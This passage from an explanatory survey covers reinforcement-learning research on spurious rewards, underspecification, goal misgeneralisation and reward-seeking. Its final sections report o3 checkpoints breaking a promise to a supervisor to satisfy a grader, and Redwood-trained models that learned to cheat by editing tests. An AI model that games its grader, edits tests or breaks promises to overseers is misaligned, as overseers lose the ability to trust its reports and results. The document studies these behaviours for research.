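Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found a large effect of this kind. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO and five different rewards. Before training, it solved 49.4% of the problems in a benchmark called MATH-500. After 300 steps, it had improved under every reward:

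| An answer earns 1 if ... | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| it is correct | 29.1 |
| it matches the original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| it matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin lands heads | 21.4 |
| it puts something in the required box | 13.8 |

The coin-toss result also held when the chance of a reward was 70%, 30% or 0.1%. When the chance was zero, nothing changed, as expected.

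Other model families behaved differently. The performance of the OLMo2 models stayed roughly flat under the spurious rewards and improved substantially only when the reward depended on the correct answer. Llama models improved little or got worse. So whether training on a random reward appears to improve mathematical ability depends on the starting model.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's existing habit of writing Python code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run the code. It did this in 65% of its answers, and those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for answers without code, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) With random rewards, the share of answers with code rose as high as 95.6%.

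They then changed the habit directly. Making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its score by 15.0 points without any training, but lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points. When they rewarded boxed answers only if these contained no Python, the gain from the box reward disappeared. The gain on MATH-500 from rewarding wrong answers remained after a similar change, so code does not explain everything.

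Shao and colleagues propose that clipping explains why random rewards would favour code. GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, so without clipping, random rewards would push any kind of answer up as often as down. With the limit at 1.2 times the old probability, a word with an old probability of 0.01 gets no further credit above 0.012. For a word with an old probability of 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore removes some of the upward pushes on rare words but not on common ones, so the model drifts towards what it already tends to do.

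In experiments by Shao and colleagues, runs without clipping did not reproduce the rise in code and accuracy over 650 steps. But they report that unclipped runs varied greatly between seeds, and some improved by chance. The first version of the paper left the exact mechanism to future work, but the abstract of the February 2026 revision presents clipping as the explanation.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. Using the same main settings, they found that accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of the words and word fragments the model produced. They also calculated that the ordinary training signal in a typical update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

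The calculation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a bias can accumulate over many updates, while the ordinary signal from random rewards points in a new direction each time and averages out. A steady bias one seventeenth the size of that signal would match the signal's cumulative effect after about 17², or 289, updates, and the original runs lasted 300 steps. The experiments without clipping are better evidence against the explanation.

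Chen and colleagues suggest that the strength of the model matters more. A strong Llama model, trained to imitate a better model's reasoning, also improved with random rewards, while a smaller Qwen model did not improve as much. Their mathematical model measures how much of the correct training signal random rewards destroy. In a group of 16 answers with 12 right ones, correct rewards would give the right answers a total advantage of 3 before scaling. Random rewards give them 0 on average, so the group loses 3. A group with only 4 right answers also loses 3. This can help explain why some models train more smoothly than others, but it can't explain why any model improves, because random rewards don't favor right answers on average.

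A third explanation is that the model had already seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gains on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and again found little benefit or some harm for a Llama model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on faulty rewards, cites evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards make Qwen models retrieve stored answers.

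The original results partly agree with this. On a 2025 competition whose questions were written after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Chen and colleagues argue that contamination can't explain everything because their Llama model improved too. But they also say that the model it was built from and the model it imitated both show contamination on MATH-500, so their result does not rule out memorisation.

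Some of the gain may also come from a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several such papers, including this one, with official or standardised results and found discrepancies. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that applying the official chat format made the untrained Qwen models much worse. If the prompt makes a model score below its real ability at the start, training can raise the score just by restoring the model's usual way of answering.

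*Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. More recent experiments support the idea that the starting point matters. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two versions of OLMo-2 were trained on identical answers with identical random rewards, and one changed more than the other. The prompt also mattered, since training on strings of random tokens had sharply different effects with and without an instruction to solve a mathematics problem.

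The result is useful for comparing objectives even without an agreed explanation. Someone who trained this Qwen model on a new reward and saw a gain of 20 points might credit the reward, but random rewards produced a gain of 21.4 points. Correct rewards produced a gain of 29.1 points, but the 7.7-point difference isn't a reliable measure of what correctness contributed, because the two effects don't simply add up. Training took a different course with correct rewards, as the model's use of code first rose and then fell while it got better at reasoning in words.

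### Distances between rewards

Researchers can also compare two reward functions without training anything. A measure called EPIC first removes differences due to potential-based shaping. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a sample of transitions, meaning steps from one state to the next, and converts it to a distance:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Multiplying a reward by a positive constant does not change its distance from another reward. Two unrelated rewards have a distance of about 0.7. If the distance is zero and the sample covers every possible transition, the two rewards have the same optimal policies, so any consistent difference in behaviour must come from how training went or which of the equally optimal policies it produced.

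Distances above zero are much harder to interpret. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the rewards that language models wrote for ten robot-arm tasks were mostly about 0.2 from the reference reward, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. But this distance did not predict how well the trained policies performed. Its rank correlation with their scores was −0.08 on those tasks and +0.08 on four others.

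The distances also depend on which transitions are sampled. The BIRD researchers took theirs from competent policies, so their distances provide little evidence about situations that only a poor or unusual policy would reach. For example, two rewards could match along the usual route but differ completely on a shortcut.

Two reward functions can have different best policies even when the distance between them, measured with a perfect sample, is small. For the coffee robot, spill penalties of 39 and 41 give almost the same reward function, but the short route is best at 39 and the long route is best at 41. Penalties of 0 and 30 are much further apart, and the short route is best at both.

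## Behaviour in situations unlike training

Cross-scoring and the other direct tests compare policies in the situations that occur in training. They leave open what a policy will do anywhere else. Let x stand for a situation, such as an office layout, P(x) for its share of training, and J_x(π) for a policy's expected return there. The objective is then

J(π) = Σ P(x) × J_x(π)

A layout that never occurs in training has P(x) = 0, so the policy's behaviour there doesn't affect its score. With ten such layouts and two routes in each, every policy that is optimal in training has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions with the same score. The version a run produces depends on how the network generalises from training, which both the settings and the seed can influence.

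Two objectives can also give the same rewards throughout training and different rewards elsewhere. For example, objective B with a penalty of 60 has a variant, B′, that penalises spills only on the short route. The training office has one ramp, on the short route, so both objectives give the same reward on every trip. Two runs with the same settings and seed will end with the same policy, whichever objective they use. If somebody then adds a ramp to the long route, the short route scores higher under B, by 10 to 6, but the long route scores higher under B′, by 12 to 10.

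Suppose that 60% of robots from the original office take the long route in the new one, whichever objective they were trained under. If researchers train one robot under each objective with different seeds, the two will choose different routes 48% of the time. In half of those cases, the robots will differ in the same way as the objectives. About one comparison in four would therefore wrongly suggest that the objectives caused the difference.

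### Models that differ only on unusual tests

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, documented this problem in predictive models. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data.

D'Amour and colleagues give the example of an epidemic. In a standard model, early infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. We can estimate only that difference from the first weeks of data. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.7 and D is 2. But the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with less than 5%. They found that the forecast depended on the value of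 D from which the fitting algorithm started.

They then trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, 50 times with different random seeds. On ordinary test images the models averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about 20 times as large. A model's accuracy on ordinary images poorly predicted its accuracy on such *stress tests*.

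Language models showed the same pattern. D'Amour and colleagues trained the model BERT from scratch five times, and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The models' ratings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. In a stress test, the correlation between each model's associations of gender with profession and actual employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

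If the only problem were a conflict between the training data and the later use, models trained identically except for the random seed should all fail in the same way. Large differences between seeds are therefore a sign of underspecification. A lack of differences is harder to interpret, because runs can share a tendency that has nothing to do with the objective.

### Running past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found such a shared leaning in CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and avoids enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

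After 200 million steps of PPO on 100,000 levels, the agent reached the coin competently. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still got through the levels, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but acts as if it were pursuing a different reward. As a control, they measured how often an agent would touch an invisible coin by accident. The agent touched the visible coin slightly more often, so the coin still had some influence.

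"Run to the end" could mean "go to the wall" or "keep moving right". To distinguish these, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right through it every time. PPO also trains a critic, a second part of the network that predicts returns, and the critic's predictions were highest just before the wall. The policy and the critic had learned from the same rewards but generalised differently.

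Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour was consistent across seeds. Running right and fetching the coin both earned 10 points on every training level, so this consistency doesn't show that the objective favoured running right. Something common to the runs must have led the agents to do so, perhaps that "move right" was easier to learn. Unlike the agents in the corridor, these agents may have learned a policy that was optimal in training.

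Adding varied situations to training helps. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. When Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*, agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level learned to collect coins wherever they were placed.

Rare situations have little effect on an average, though. Suppose the ramp is on the long route instead of the short one in 1% of the coffee robot's training trips. With a penalty of 60, a robot that always leaves by the left-hand door then earns 6 on those trips instead of 16. This lowers its average return over all trips by only 0.1, so training can get within 0.1 of the best return without removing the habit.

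*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes minimising the largest expected regret in any situation, which is 10 for this robot. It proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises average return, but not when it approximately minimises the largest regret. In grid-world tests, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, although they did not always find the policy that minimises the largest regret.

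### Preferences that depend on the seed or on earlier training

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained 100 agents on a smaller version of the task, changing only the seed. Most stayed competent in the new mazes, where a trained agent typically reached an object in about 4 steps, compared with 96 for random movement. Given the same choice as before, most strongly preferred the gem. But when the researchers made the red line green, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem.

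This is probably because the agents see images as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow appears in both the red and green channels, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either one. Agents that rely on the green channel can still see a green line, while those that rely on the red channel see only the gem. A further test with plain black backgrounds supports this explanation. In that test, agents' choices between a green and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in their choices between the gem and a red line. Testing only the original red line would have made the preference seem fairly stable.

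Earlier training also affects behaviour in new situations. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents to reach one kind of object and then, in many cases, a second kind. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. The choices were fairly coherent. When the researchers fitted a score for each object to some of an agent's choices, the scores correctly predicted which object it would choose more often in 90% of the other pairs. Preferences from the first stage often persisted after the second.

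A simplified version of their model shows how. Let an object's value be the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. Training raises both equally until the goal object is worth 4:

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red diamond only | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The last two agents finished training on the same objective, and both value a red diamond at 4. If black has a value of 0, the first prefers a black cross to a black diamond, by 2 to 1, while the second prefers the diamond, by 2 to 0.

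Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so a difference between two particular agents could be due to chance. They argue that their many combinations of colours and shapes partly make up for this. Their argument is reasonable for patterns averaged over dozens of agents, but it applies less to any single pair.

### What the goal claim needs

The optimum claim is about behaviour in the situations the objective scored. To support the goal claim, researchers also have to specify new situations where pursuing the objective and following some simpler rule lead to different actions. Moving the coin away from the wall creates such a situation, but making the levels longer would not.

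The agent must also keep enough of its ability for its choices to indicate its goal, because an agent that gets stuck in a corner provides little evidence about it. A claim that the objective produces policies with this goal must also hold across training runs.

### Whether trained policies pursue reward

"Fetch the coin" and "get reward" are also different goals, even though they coincide in CoinRun. In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner disputed the common assumption that reinforcement learning produces agents that seek reward. He restricted the argument to algorithms that adjust the policy directly, such as PPO and the older REINFORCE. After action a in situation s, REINFORCE makes the update

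θ ← θ + α × R × ∇log π(a|s)

where R is the return that followed. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Reward enters training as a number that sets the size and direction of each update.
2. The policy chooses actions from its observations, and these need not include the reward.
3. Training therefore strengthens whatever computation led to rewarded actions, whether or not that computation involved any representation of reward.
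4. So a policy can earn a high reward without having reward as its goal.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites Turner for this last point. For example, the CoinRun agent runs past the only source of reward in the level.

Critics mostly accept the first premise but object to the second because some policies do observe rewards. Imagine a network that repeatedly chooses between two levers, one that gives a reward 80% of the time and one that gives a reward 20% of the time. During training, these probabilities sometimes swap. A network without inputs can only learn a fixed choice, so it will keep pulling the same lever after a swap. A network that receives the history of its rewards can learn to switch. Each failure multiplies the odds of a recent swap by four, so if the odds start at 1 to 99, the best rule is to switch after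 four failures in a row. The network can follow this rule with its weights frozen, and REINFORCE can train it to do so.

Another objection is that the rule that trained a policy doesn't settle how the policy itself works. Evolution does not plan, but it produced people who plan how to win at Go. Similarly, an algorithm that only reinforces past actions could produce a policy that works out how to earn reward. A third objection is that the argument may not apply to systems that plan. AlphaZero searches ahead for moves with a high predicted result, so it pursues its reward by design, and future systems may do more of this kind of planning. In reply, people can also plan, yet they often pursue things that have been rewarding, such as their families' welfare, at the expense of their own pleasure.

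These replies refute any general rule that such algorithms never produce reward-seeking policies, but they don't refute step 4, which is only the claim that high reward is insufficient evidence of reward-seeking. Even the network with the levers may be following the numbers in its input, in which case it would keep following them if somebody replaced them with false ones. Its training never included a case where following the numbers and seeking reward led to different behaviour. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a particular policy seeks reward.

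### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, ran such an experiment on language models. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its *grader* rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores its answers. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the developers' wishes behaves the same as one that follows the grader, so adding more such situations to training can't distinguish the two models.

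The researchers made the two disagree by changing the model's beliefs. They generated thousands of articles, memos and other documents from a fictional world in which, for instance, the grader rewards one style of Python code and users prefer another. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The measure is

(share of answers in style 1 when the grader prefers style 1 and users prefer style 2) − (the same share when the preferences are swapped)

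A positive value means the model follows the grader's preference over the opposing party's. The opposing party is necessary because a model that learns only the grader's preference may infer that users share it.

To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four kinds of test.

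They then examined four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Over 14 coding tests, the average preference for the grader grew as training went on, while preferences among the other parties changed much less. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. This is how often it broke the promise:

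| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before fine-tuning, so learning that the leadership wanted honesty had hardly any effect, whereas learning that the grader wanted it had a large effect.

Reward-seeking was also stronger in two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, where they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On short Python problems, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

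This is good evidence that these checkpoints responded to beliefs about the grader. It doesn't show whether pleasing the grader was an end in itself or a means to something else, and the fine-tuning may have changed the models in other ways.

There is much less evidence about variation between runs. The uncertainty intervals reflect the number of test answers, about 300 per condition in the promise test. The main coding experiment used 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint, one for each combination of style feature, pair of parties and direction. Repeating one combination five times would measure its fine-tuning noise, but not how much a second run of reinforcement learning would differ from the first. All four o3 checkpoints come from a single run, as Højmark and colleagues acknowledge. The results agree across features and pairings, so luck in fine-tuning is unlikely to have produced the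 whole trend, but one run can't show how often this kind of training has the same effect.

### Repeating the stability checks in new situations

Policies with the same training scores can still behave differently in new situations. To support a claim about those situations, researchers therefore have to repeat the stability checks there, measuring the relevant behaviour for every seed, learning rate and budget they compare.

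Suppose they train ten coffee robots under A and ten under B with a penalty of 60, and want to claim that the penalty teaches robots to avoid ramps. They test the robots in the training office and in one where the ramp has moved to the long route. Here is an invented result:

| Robots that cross the ramp | Under A | Under B |
|---|---|---|
| Training office | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Ramp moved | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
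| Ramp moved, lower learning rate in training | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

In the training office, the result is very clear (p ≈ 0.00001), and every robot has found the best route for its objective. In the new office, the robots trained with the penalty cross the ramp more often than those trained without it (p ≈ 0.01). Six of the ten apparently learned to use the left-hand door. The assignment claim holds in both offices, but the goal claim is false for most robots trained under B at the original learning rate.

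The lower learning rate seems to help, but a difference between six and two out of ten could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.17). The earlier formula for the number of runs gives

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.20 / 0.4² ≈ 20

robots per learning rate to detect a difference of this size. Here 0.20 is the average variance between robots in the new office. In the training office that variance is zero, so someone who planned the experiment from training results would have expected a couple of robots to be enough. Longer training needs the same check in the new office.

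Observing rare behaviours requires far more runs. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 512 agents to reach a white line, again varying only the seed. Only one navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If one run in 512 produces such an agent, researchers would need about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.
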